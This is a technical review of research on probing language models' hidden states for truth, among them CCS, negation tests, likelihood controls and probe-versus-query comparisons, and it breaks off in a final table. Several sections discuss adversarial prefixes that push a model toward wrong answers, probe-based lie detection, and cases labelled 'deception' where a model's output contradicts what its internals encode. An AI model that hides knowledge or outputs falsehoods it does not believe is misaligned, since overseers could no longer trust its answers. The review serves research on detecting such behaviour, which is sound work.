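Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. GPT-J generates text from left to right. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. RoBERTa and DeBERTa fill in masked words, so the researchers fine-tuned both to classify whether one sentence follows from another and used those classifications as the models' answers. They drew 1,000 examples with balanced labels from each dataset (500 from COPA) and split them once, with 60% for training and 40% for testing. They phrased each task in about nine ways and averaged the results.

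The likelihood baseline is zero-shot answering, where the prompt contains no worked examples and the prediction is whichever of the two answers has the higher log-probability per token. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states serves as a ceiling. The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples.

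| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beats plain zero-shot answering by 8.4 points. But models often favour one answer word regardless of the question. Calibrated zero-shot corrects for this by answering "Yes" only if the score for "Yes" exceeds the score for "No" by more than $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that half of the predictions are "Yes". This needs no labels, but it assumes that the correct answers are split evenly between "Yes" and "No". Adding the threshold closes 4.4 points of the 8.4-point gap.

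Calibrated zero-shot is also the fairer comparison, because CCS has a similar correction built in. The averaged prediction $\tilde p_i$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p_i^+ > p_i^-$. Since both contain the same $b$, that condition reduces to

$$\theta \cdot (\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-) > 0$$

Normalisation makes the average of $\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$ zero, so the cut-off always lies at the average score, which suits balanced data.

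The remaining 4-point gain varies widely across models. T5 gains 12.7 points, from outputs that were not far above chance, while RoBERTa loses 2.2. Without T5, the average margin over calibrated zero-shot is below 2 points. T0, which is excluded from the averages, scores much lower with CCS (77.6%) than with its calibrated answers (90.5%).

### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues found more persuasive evidence when they tried to make UnifiedQA answer wrongly. They put several questions with absurd answers before each prompt, including an answer that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The model's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

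This is stronger evidence than the 4-point average gap, which could come from one weak model or from answer words that fit the outputs poorly. Here the model and the questions stay the same and only the prefix changes. If CCS had been detecting the answer UnifiedQA was about to give, its accuracy should have fallen too. Instead, its margin grew from 1.7 points to 12.9.

CCS's robustness to the prefix depends on which hidden states it uses. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. With states from the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. So the information was available in the encoder, and the prefix disrupted something later in the model.

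It is less clear how the prefix affected the answers. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy, rather than the falsehoods. On movie reviews, the prefix made numbers more probable as answers, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. The prefix also worked on only one model, UnifiedQA. For the other five, calibrated zero-shot accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points, and for two of them it rose. Without the prefix, UnifiedQA answered 80.4% correctly, only 3.4 points below CCS with the prefix. The test therefore shows that the encoder keeps information that is missing from the output when the output is disrupted. It is much weaker evidence that the encoder holds answers that UnifiedQA can't give under normal conditions.

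A second test with poor outputs has the same limitation. On Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues used DeBERTa without the fine-tuning and put the answer word in the middle of the prompt, where the output at the last token should reveal little about it. CCS reached 93.7% and the calibrated outputs 71.6%, but this setup deliberately made the outputs uninformative, and a better prompt might have produced a much stronger baseline.

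### Choosing the sign with the test labels

To decide which of the two groups means "Yes", Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the better one. With 400 test examples and no signal at all, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and taking the better of the two raises the average to

$$50 + 2.5\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 52\%$$

Choosing the better of the two assignments hardly matters for a probe that is right 80% of the time, since the better assignment is almost always the correct one. It does matter near chance, where several of the models were on some tasks. The zero-shot answers are scored under only one assignment.

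Chance is also a poor baseline. A probe with random weights is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so with a fixed sign it gets 50% on average. But if correct and incorrect answers differ strongly in the hidden states, many random directions will pick up some of that difference, and choosing the sign after scoring turns 30% accuracy into 70%. In an online replication, random probes scored this way got about 75% on average on some of the easier datasets. A CCS result therefore has to beat random probes scored in the same way, as well as the model's answers. The simplest fix is to set the sign using labelled training examples. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that needs no labels, though they didn't use it in their evaluation: if two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the group containing the statement that both are true must be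 the "false" group.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Two of the ten datasets involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, and two involve classifying texts by topic. Others involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, or choosing the ending that suits a story. The yes-or-no questions in BoolQ come with a passage that contains the answer. A correct label for a movie review is "true" only in the sense that it fits the review, and a probe can get it right by detecting sentiment, which doesn't require knowledge of facts about the world.

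Burns and colleagues trained a probe only on Amazon reviews, and it averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, about as good as training on each dataset separately. A pure sentiment detector could not do that. This suggests the probe picks up something that correct answers to different tasks have in common. But they chose the probe's sign on every test set, which makes transfer look easier than it is, because a probe that got a new task consistently backwards would still score well.

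### Whichever feature is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that CCS finds whatever feature stands out most in the hidden states, which may or may not be knowledge. Their argument starts from the loss. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and suppose a probe outputs $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. Then

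$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min(h(q), 1 - h(q))^2 = 0$$

The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to every question is just $h(q)$. So low loss gives no reason to think that a probe has found the truth. The proof shows that such probes exist, and Farquhar and colleagues are careful to add that a linear probe may be unable to express them, or that training may never find them. (A linear probe with more weights than training examples can come very close to most of them on its training data, though.)

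Their experiments show that training does find such features. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each movie-review prompt and trained probes on the hidden states of Chinchilla-70B, a left-to-right model. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated the two words perfectly. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only the word would violate the consistency condition, and the hidden states must therefore also have represented the combination of word and answer.

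A less artificial version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was weaker and became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may not be tracking an opinion, since they could make the same predictions by detecting whether one label appears twice or "positive" and "negative" each appear once.

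The consistency condition contributes little to CCS's accuracy. Principal component analysis, which does not use the condition, takes the direction in which the differences $\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$ vary most. It averaged 70.1% in the 2022 experiments, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. On ordinary review prompts, the correct answer may be what varies most between pairs once normalisation has removed the effect of the answer words.

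This objection weakens the claim that CCS can identify knowledge without labels, but it mostly doesn't affect the prefix result. The prefix was the same for every question, so it added no new feature for CCS to find by mistake, and the encoder states did contain the information the probe needed. For the same reason, the prefix test can't show what CCS would do if a more prominent feature varied from question to question.

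A better consistency condition might solve the problem if, as Burns has suggested, a model has few features that behave like truth, since one could then list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting text from the internet requires representing what many people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

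### Label-free probes in 2026

Later work has mostly supported that worry. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, principal component analysis and label-free prompting on data with more realistic distractions. They compared these methods with baselines (zero-shot answers, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and random probes) and with ceilings (a supervised probe and a prompt with correct labels). When the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On statements by politicians, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. No method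 was reliable across all the tests, even though the researchers chose whichever sign gave each label-free probe the higher AUROC.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) makes a narrower claim for a method that takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one hidden state from the other, and finds the main direction of the differences. Which statement is true affects only the sign, which Vicidomini sets on training folds, but writing the pairs still requires knowing the facts. On 45 pairs of common facts, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for a supervised probe and an average of 0.588 after shuffling the labels. Those comparisons rule out luck, but they don't include the log-probability of the two statements, which could well be enough to identify the true one. When the pairs mixed affirmative and negated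 statements, the main direction separated affirmation from negation instead of truth from falsehood, much as Farquhar and colleagues would predict.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, return to the comparison with the model's own answers. They train a probe with labels while asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct, then change the instruction, for instance by asking whether it is incorrect. Labels play no part in the next step, which compares hidden states for the same proposed answer under different instructions, finds the few directions that change most, and removes them from the probe's weights. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset, the negated question gave these AUROCs:

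| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Model's own answer | 0.665 |
| Original probe | 0.650 |
| Probe after removing those directions | 0.802 |
| Probe trained with labels on the negated question | 0.805 |

Recalibrating the model's answers could not close this gap in AUROC, and the result covers more models than the prefix test did. But the strongest output baseline is the model's answer to the question without the negation. Based on the average drop that Jang and colleagues report, that baseline's AUROC was about 0.79, only slightly below the corrected probe's 0.802 on the negated question.

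## True and false statements whose likelihood is controlled

False statements usually contain less likely words than true ones. "The atomic number of hydrogen is 34" is false, and a model trained on a lot of text about hydrogen will also give "34" a low probability. A probe that separates this statement from the true version may only be detecting likelihood. To distinguish truth from likelihood, researchers need statements that are true but unlikely, or false but likely.

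### A held-out topic

Much of this work builds on a dataset from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). It has 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell filled in sentences from tables, using a value from another row, picked at random, to make the false ones. For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and dropped 48 that human checkers questioned.

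Their probe is a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it can't rely on cues specific to one topic, such as the names of obscure countries. But holding out a topic doesn't control for likelihood, since a value from a random row tends to be improbable whatever the topic.

These are the average accuracies for OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta:

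| Method | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Probe on layer 20 | 71.0 |
| Is the statement more probable after "It is true that" or "It is false that"? | 55.9 |
| Same network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older model | 54.3 |
| Prompt with three labelled examples | 53.7 |
| Prompt with five labelled examples | 53.7 |

On OPT-6.7b, the probe beat the strongest baseline by 15 points. The probe was more accurate on LLaMA-2-7B, at 83.0%, but Azaria and Mitchell did not run the output baselines on that model. For both models, the probe accuracy comes from whichever of five layers scored highest on the test set.

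The margin depends as much on OPT-6.7b as on the probe, since the model never got above 52% when asked directly without examples. Haller and colleagues found P(True) nearly perfect on simple statements from the same dataset when they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Azaria and Mitchell argued that length and word frequency make a sentence's probability a poor guide to its truth, but they did not test this obvious baseline on their dataset. They only listed 17 example statements. OPT-6.7b gives the false statement "The Earth is flat" a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the true statement "The world is round and rotates" about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Over all 17, ranking by probability gives an AUROC of 0.24 and ranking by the probe's output gives 0.97. The gap is large, but the examples were hand-picked, and one of the true statements has a typo in it.

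They also trained the probe on shuffled labels. It fitted only 62.5% of the training statements, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, and they concluded that the probe trained on real labels must be using real structure in the data. It probably was, but as with control tasks, that structure could just as easily be plausibility as truth.

### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe for LLaMA-30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true.

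| Layer | Scientific facts (%) | Negated facts, no negations in training (%) | Negated facts, some negations in training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

An accuracy of 37% is well below chance. If the probe had ignored "not", it would have given a statement and its negation the same answer, and its accuracy would have fallen from 82% on the originals to roughly 18% on the negations. So "not" has some effect on the probe's output, but less than whether the other words belong together. On negated statements about companies, accuracy was closer to chance, between 43% and 56%.

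The last column has a leakage problem, although it looks like stronger evidence against the probes because their training data now included 550 negated statements about companies. The training data also included the original scientific facts, and a probe that memorises "The earth orbits the sun" as true will tend to get "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" wrong. Grouped folds prevent this reversed leakage. The middle column doesn't have this problem, because Levinstein and Herrmann left the scientific facts out of training there.

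They concluded that the probe had learned some feature that matches truth only on the original data, possibly "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most Westerners". Training without labels, using CCS, didn't help. When trained on statements paired with their negations, the CCS probe at layer 56 reached a very low loss but only 56.8% accuracy. Its average output was .990 for affirmative statements and .012 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect "not".

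### A threshold that changes sign

Negation also reverses the correlation between truth and likelihood. For statements of the form "The Spanish word X means Y", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of .95 between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns, but −.89 when "means" is replaced with "does not mean". The reversal is weaker for the city statements mentioned earlier (.85 and −.63).

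It is easy to misread −.89 as a sign that likelihood fails on negated statements. A correlation of −.89 is nearly as useful for prediction as one of .95, provided that the classifier can learn the sign. Take four statements with invented log-probabilities, and suppose for now that the word "not" costs nothing:

| | Likely ending (−12) | Unlikely ending (−20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative | "Paris is in France" (true) | "Paris is in Peru" (false) |
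| Negated | "Paris is not in France" (false) | "Paris is not in Peru" (true) |

The likelihood baseline learns "true if above −16" when fitted on the affirmative statements, and gets both right. The same rule gets both negated statements wrong. If the researcher refits the baseline on the negated statements alone, it learns "true if below −16" and gets both right. No threshold, in either direction, gets more than two of the four statements right.

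A probe trained and tested only on negated statements can also do well by detecting likely endings and answering "false". A probe's accuracy on negated statements counts against the plausibility explanation only if the probe was trained on affirmative and negated statements together, or trained on affirmative statements and applied to negated ones without refitting.

Even on pooled data, a likelihood baseline can exceed 50% accuracy. If "not" lowers the two negated statements' scores by 2, to −14 and −22, the rule "true if above −13" classifies three of the four statements correctly, although the AUROC is still 0.5. Researchers therefore have to fit and score the baseline rather than assume it performs at chance.

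Pooling also doesn't rule out a classifier that uses only how likely the ending is and whether the sentence contains "not". Such a classifier can get all four statements right by reversing its rule for negated sentences. A weighted sum of the two features can't. The two true statements contain one likely ending and one "not" between them, and so do the two false ones, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same total. A linear probe that succeeds on pooled data must therefore use something in the hidden states beyond these two features. Azaria and Mitchell's network is non-linear, so it could in principle get all four right from the two features alone.

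### A probe trained on likely text

Marks and Tegmark built simpler datasets than Azaria and Mitchell's, with statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. They also sampled countries for the false statements at the same frequency as in the true ones, so an ending such as "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

To test plausibility directly, they had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of text and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These texts aren't factual statements, so a probe trained to separate the two kinds of ending learns likelihood rather than truth. The probe classified the Spanish vocabulary statements accurately, as the .95 correlation between truth and likelihood would suggest, but did worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated.

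Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better. With LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the same with "smaller") correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements. This transfer across topics is impressive, but a probe for plausibility would also do well on that test set. Adding negated city statements to the training data provided better evidence. It raised average accuracy on other datasets, mainly because the probes got better at negated Spanish vocabulary, where a threshold carried over from ordinary vocabulary would be wrong most of the time.

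The results also depended on model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, the "larger" and "smaller" statements separate in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one kind would tend to reverse the labels on the other. In the 70B model, they separate in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like "close association" between words, while larger ones also represent truth. They tested prompting with worked examples as an output baseline, but found it surprisingly weak and left it out of their main comparison. The transfer results are therefore better evidence that the probes aren't just tracking plausibility than that they outperform the model's own answers.

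### Changing the hidden states

Accurate transfer still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann describe someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts contain information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. A probe might similarly extract accurate predictions from hidden states that play a different role in the model.

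Marks and Tegmark's interventions, which shift hidden states along a probe's direction, test for use. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ in the model's output, with $D^{+}$ for true statements, $D^{-}$ for false ones, and $D^{-}_{*}$ for false ones after the change. The effect on false statements is

$$\frac{D^{-}_{*} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}$$

If $D^{+}$ is 0.8 and $D^{-}$ is −0.8, an intervention that moves the false statements to 0.4 has an effect of 1.2/1.6 = .75. These are the results on Spanish vocabulary:

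| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |
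| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |

Adding negated cities to the training data increased the mass-mean direction's effect in all four conditions, which fits the idea that the added data makes the direction depend less on plausibility. But in the 70B model, the likelihood direction was better at making the model treat false statements as true (.68) than the mass-mean direction trained on cities alone (.58). It was much worse at making the model treat true statements as false (.27 against .89).

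The choice of test statements makes these numbers hard to interpret. On Spanish vocabulary, truth and log-probability almost coincide, so an intervention that makes the model treat a statement as more plausible should also make it more likely to label the statement true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this as a reason the likelihood direction worked so well. Negated vocabulary statements would be a better test, because a plausibility direction should push the model's answers the wrong way on them.

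### The case for a general truth direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the failure on negated statements that leaves room for a general representation of truth. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average for that set of statements, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues fit both by least squares.

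In this model, true and false affirmative statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements alone points along $t_G + t_P$. True and false negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. The average gap between their scores on that probe is therefore proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones on average. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks them backwards, which would produce accuracies like Levinstein and Herrmann's 37%, though their probe was non-linear, so this is only an analogy. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a linear probe cancel $t_P$ and keep $t_G$.

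Like $t_P$, log-probability changes the sign of its correlation with truth when "not" is added, so $t_P$ may represent plausibility, or the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark describe. If so, the likelihood problem that Marks and Tegmark raise and the negation problem that Levinstein and Herrmann raise have the same cause.

Bürger and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. They fitted the directions on all topics but one and measured AUROC on the topic left out. AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while along $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or" and on German translations, all absent from the training data. A similar pair of directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral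 and LLaMA-2 models. They report that a classifier built on these directions was 94% accurate both at telling true statements from false ones and at detecting lies, though transfer to new kinds of lies is a harder test.

$t_G$ works on both sides of the reversal without refitting, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply track plausibility. This is weaker evidence that it represents truth. Most of the statements are short and uncontroversial, so the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate these properties. Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem is hard to avoid, because a supervised probe needs statements that people can label with confidence, and people already agree on most of those.

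How general the direction appears depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. Changing the grammar and topic of simple statements makes them only modestly different. Haller and colleagues note that many studies have found that truth probes fail to transfer between datasets and tasks, although some have found transfer between tasks that require similar skills.

### False statements that the model finds likely

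Like negation, plausible false statements can break the link between truth and likelihood. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results closely, with 82.8% for LLaMA-2-7B against the original 83.0%. They then replaced the random false statements with plausible ones.

For each fact, they put every value of the same kind into the sentence and computed the perplexity of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the per-token log-probability, so it is low for text the model expects. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, assuming that the model knows such facts. They drew the false version from those with less than 1.1 times the perplexity of the true one, favouring the most plausible. False statements in the new dataset often had lower perplexity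 than the true ones.

A probe trained on the original dataset and relying only on likelihood should do no better than chance on these statements, and perhaps worse. This is how the probe on layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7B did:

| Held-out topic | Random false statements (%) | Plausible false statements (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| Inventions | 88.5 | 78.9 |
| Elements | 70.1 | 68.0 |
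| Animals | 78.8 | 58.4 |
| Companies | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Average | 83.2 | 74.5 |

The probe kept most of its accuracy, so it can't have been using likelihood alone. For cities, the control made almost no difference. For animals, accuracy after the control was 58.4%, which is based on only 116 statements and isn't clearly above chance. With OPT-6.7b, the five-topic average at layer 20 fell from 71.9% to 64.8%. Retraining on the plausible statements raised the LLaMA-2-7B average only a little, to 76.9%.

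Servedio and colleagues take this as support for the view that hidden states encode truth even when output probabilities don't show it. That seems right for sentence probability, but they didn't score log-probability on the new statements, so its exact accuracy there is unknown. They also didn't ask the models directly whether those statements were true.

### Facts from the model's own answers

A probe meant to catch a model's errors has to work on text the model itself writes, where the evidence is less encouraging. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual statements and labelled them by hand. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 63.6%, because it classified too many statements as true. Using 30% of the statements to set a new threshold raised its accuracy on the rest to 71.3%.

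Servedio and colleagues made a much harder test. They asked each model every question in part of the quiz dataset TriviaQA ten times, and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini marked the answers. Probes trained on questions from 13 quiz websites and tested on those from a fourteenth reached an average accuracy of at best 59.4% for LLaMA-2-7B and 58.3% for OPT-6.7b, and tuning the threshold didn't help.

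Because the model produced both the right and the wrong answers, this design makes plausibility a weaker cue. But it also selects the questions on which the model is least reliable. Servedio and colleagues assume that a model that is right half the time has the relevant knowledge and sometimes hallucinates. It could just as well be guessing between two candidates, in which case its hidden states would contain little information about which one is true. Any errors GPT-4o mini made in marking the answers would lower the accuracy further. So 59% is poor for a practical error detector, but it doesn't show that these models lack internal knowledge of facts they answer more consistently.

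### Rewording the statements

Haller and colleagues tested whether truth can still be decoded when a statement keeps its meaning but stops looking like familiar text. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them. They trained new probes for each version, so a drop in AUROC can't come from using a probe on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. They then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity.

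For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slopes were −.43 for the linear probe, −.46 for the non-linear probe and −.64 for P(True). But the probes had an advantage because they could adapt to each kind of rewording, while P(True) had only six worked examples in its prompt. The sizes of the slopes also need some caution, because the slope for the non-linear probe on MMLU, a set of exam questions, is −1.76 in one passage and −.53 in another, with no obvious difference in set-up.

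When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, AUROC started higher but fell at least as steeply as on the full set. They conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to wording. Alternatively, heavy typos may make statements harder to read, which would affect a model with robust knowledge too.

Translation worsened the probes' performance but barely changed perplexity, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't explain the whole decline. This result is hard to reconcile with Bürger and colleagues' finding that $t_G$ generalizes to German. Translation quality may partly explain the difference. A native speaker checked the German statements, whereas Haller and colleagues used a machine-translation model for the French and Spanish ones.

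Negation left the non-linear probe's AUROC unchanged. Haller and colleagues infer that the underlying representation is robust to "not", and that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe. This may be right, but a probe retrained on negated statements can also succeed by learning plausibility with the sign reversed. Bürger and colleagues' $t_G$ is better evidence for the same conclusion, because a single direction separates true from false among both affirmative and negated statements, on a topic it wasn't fitted to.

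## Trained probes against untrained queries on question answering

A probe often learns from hundreds of labelled examples, while the direct question it is compared with often uses none. Some or all of the probe's margin may therefore come from the labels. A few hundred labels can teach a probe what the task is, where to put the threshold, and how a dataset's correct answers tend to be worded, though not the answers to held-out questions about other facts. An untrained query relies only on the information in its prompt.

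### Two models and three datasets

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with queries on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models, using three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions taken from searches, and CREAK contains true and false assertions written by crowd workers. SciQ contains science exam questions, and they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each.

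The query compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", or for the two SciQ answers, and picks the more probable one. The probe is a logistic regression trained on each dataset's training split. Its input is the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the question and answer.

| Dataset | Model | Query (%) | Probe (%) | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 |
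| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 2.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |

The BoolQ results are very weak evidence, because about 62% of the answers are "yes" and neither method clearly beats always answering "yes". On CREAK the probes beat the queries by large margins, but the queries' accuracy was close to chance. Liu, Casper and colleagues used a single prompt template per experiment and think it likely that better prompts would change the results substantially, especially on CREAK. They also didn't fit a threshold to the queries, the correction that closed about half of CCS's lead over zero-shot answering.

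### When the probe and the query disagree

The probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the queries were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. Liu, Casper and colleagues argue that this difference largely explains the probes' success. But better calibration does not necessarily improve accuracy. Shrinking all of a query's probabilities towards 50% would correct overconfidence without changing which answer ranks higher. Accuracy would change only if the probabilities shifted towards one answer, such as "false".

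They sort the disagreements by confidence. In confabulation, the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the query gives a wrong answer with high confidence and the probe gives the right one with high confidence. They put "deception" in quotation marks and don't claim that the models intend anything. In heterogeneity, each method does better on a different subset of questions.

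If models usually contained the right answer and output a different one, "deception" should be common. It was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors there. The prompt worked worst on CREAK, and a query that confidently favours one answer regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern.

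A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 validation examples, beat the probe in four of six cases. The largest gain was on SciQ with GPT-J, from 88.6% to 90.5%. So the queries provided some information that the probes did not. Liu, Casper and colleagues infer that the hidden states must encode some of it non-linearly. A simpler explanation may be that the query's probabilities come from hidden states before the end of the answer, while the probe uses only the state at the end.

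### Giving the query the same labels

To find out how much the labels mattered, Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, which changed its weights, and then queried it. The probe on the original model was 1.7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned query on BoolQ, but the fine-tuned query was 6.9 points more accurate on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK.

This control splits the original margin into two parts:

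$$\underbrace{S_{\text{probe}} - S_{\text{query}}}_{\text{reported margin}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{probe}} - S_{\text{tuned query}})}_{\text{margin with labels for both}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{tuned query}} - S_{\text{query}})}_{\text{what labels add to the query}}$$

Combining the control with the GPT2-XL accuracies above gives:

| Dataset | Reported margin | Margin with labels for both | What labels add to the query |
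| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 1.1 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| SciQ | 2.7 | −6.9 | 9.6 |
| CREAK | 12.4 | −4.0 | 16.4 |

On the two datasets where the methods clearly beat guessing, fine-tuning on labels improved the query's results by more than the probe's lead over the untrained query. This refutes the claim that these probes beat what GPT2-XL can output, but the probes may still have found internal knowledge. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, while the probe can only weight the numbers in one hidden state, so the probe could lose to a fine-tuned model even if the information was there before fine-tuning.

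### The universal hyperplane and its baselines

Liu, Chen and colleagues (a different Liu) gave their baselines some supervision. They trained their probes on 41 datasets, using up to 800 examples from each, to find a single hyperplane, or flat boundary, that separates true from false everywhere. They tested it on eight other datasets of closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completions.

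The researchers also used the labels to choose which parts of the model to probe. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, they trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset and trained the final probe on the combined outputs of those heads.

The probability baseline usually had five correct worked examples in its prompt and a threshold tuned on labelled data. Self-evaluation, a form of P(True) that picks the more probable of "correct" and "wrong", usually had five labelled examples and no tuned threshold. For summaries, which are long, the probability baseline had three examples and self-evaluation had none.

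The comparison used three levels of transfer. In the cross-task setting, no training dataset was of the same kind as the test dataset. The cross-domain setting added other datasets of the same kind, and the in-domain setting added training examples from the test dataset itself. At each level, the baselines' examples and thresholds came from datasets about as close to the test dataset as the probes' training data.

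| Average accuracy (%) | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 60.9 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
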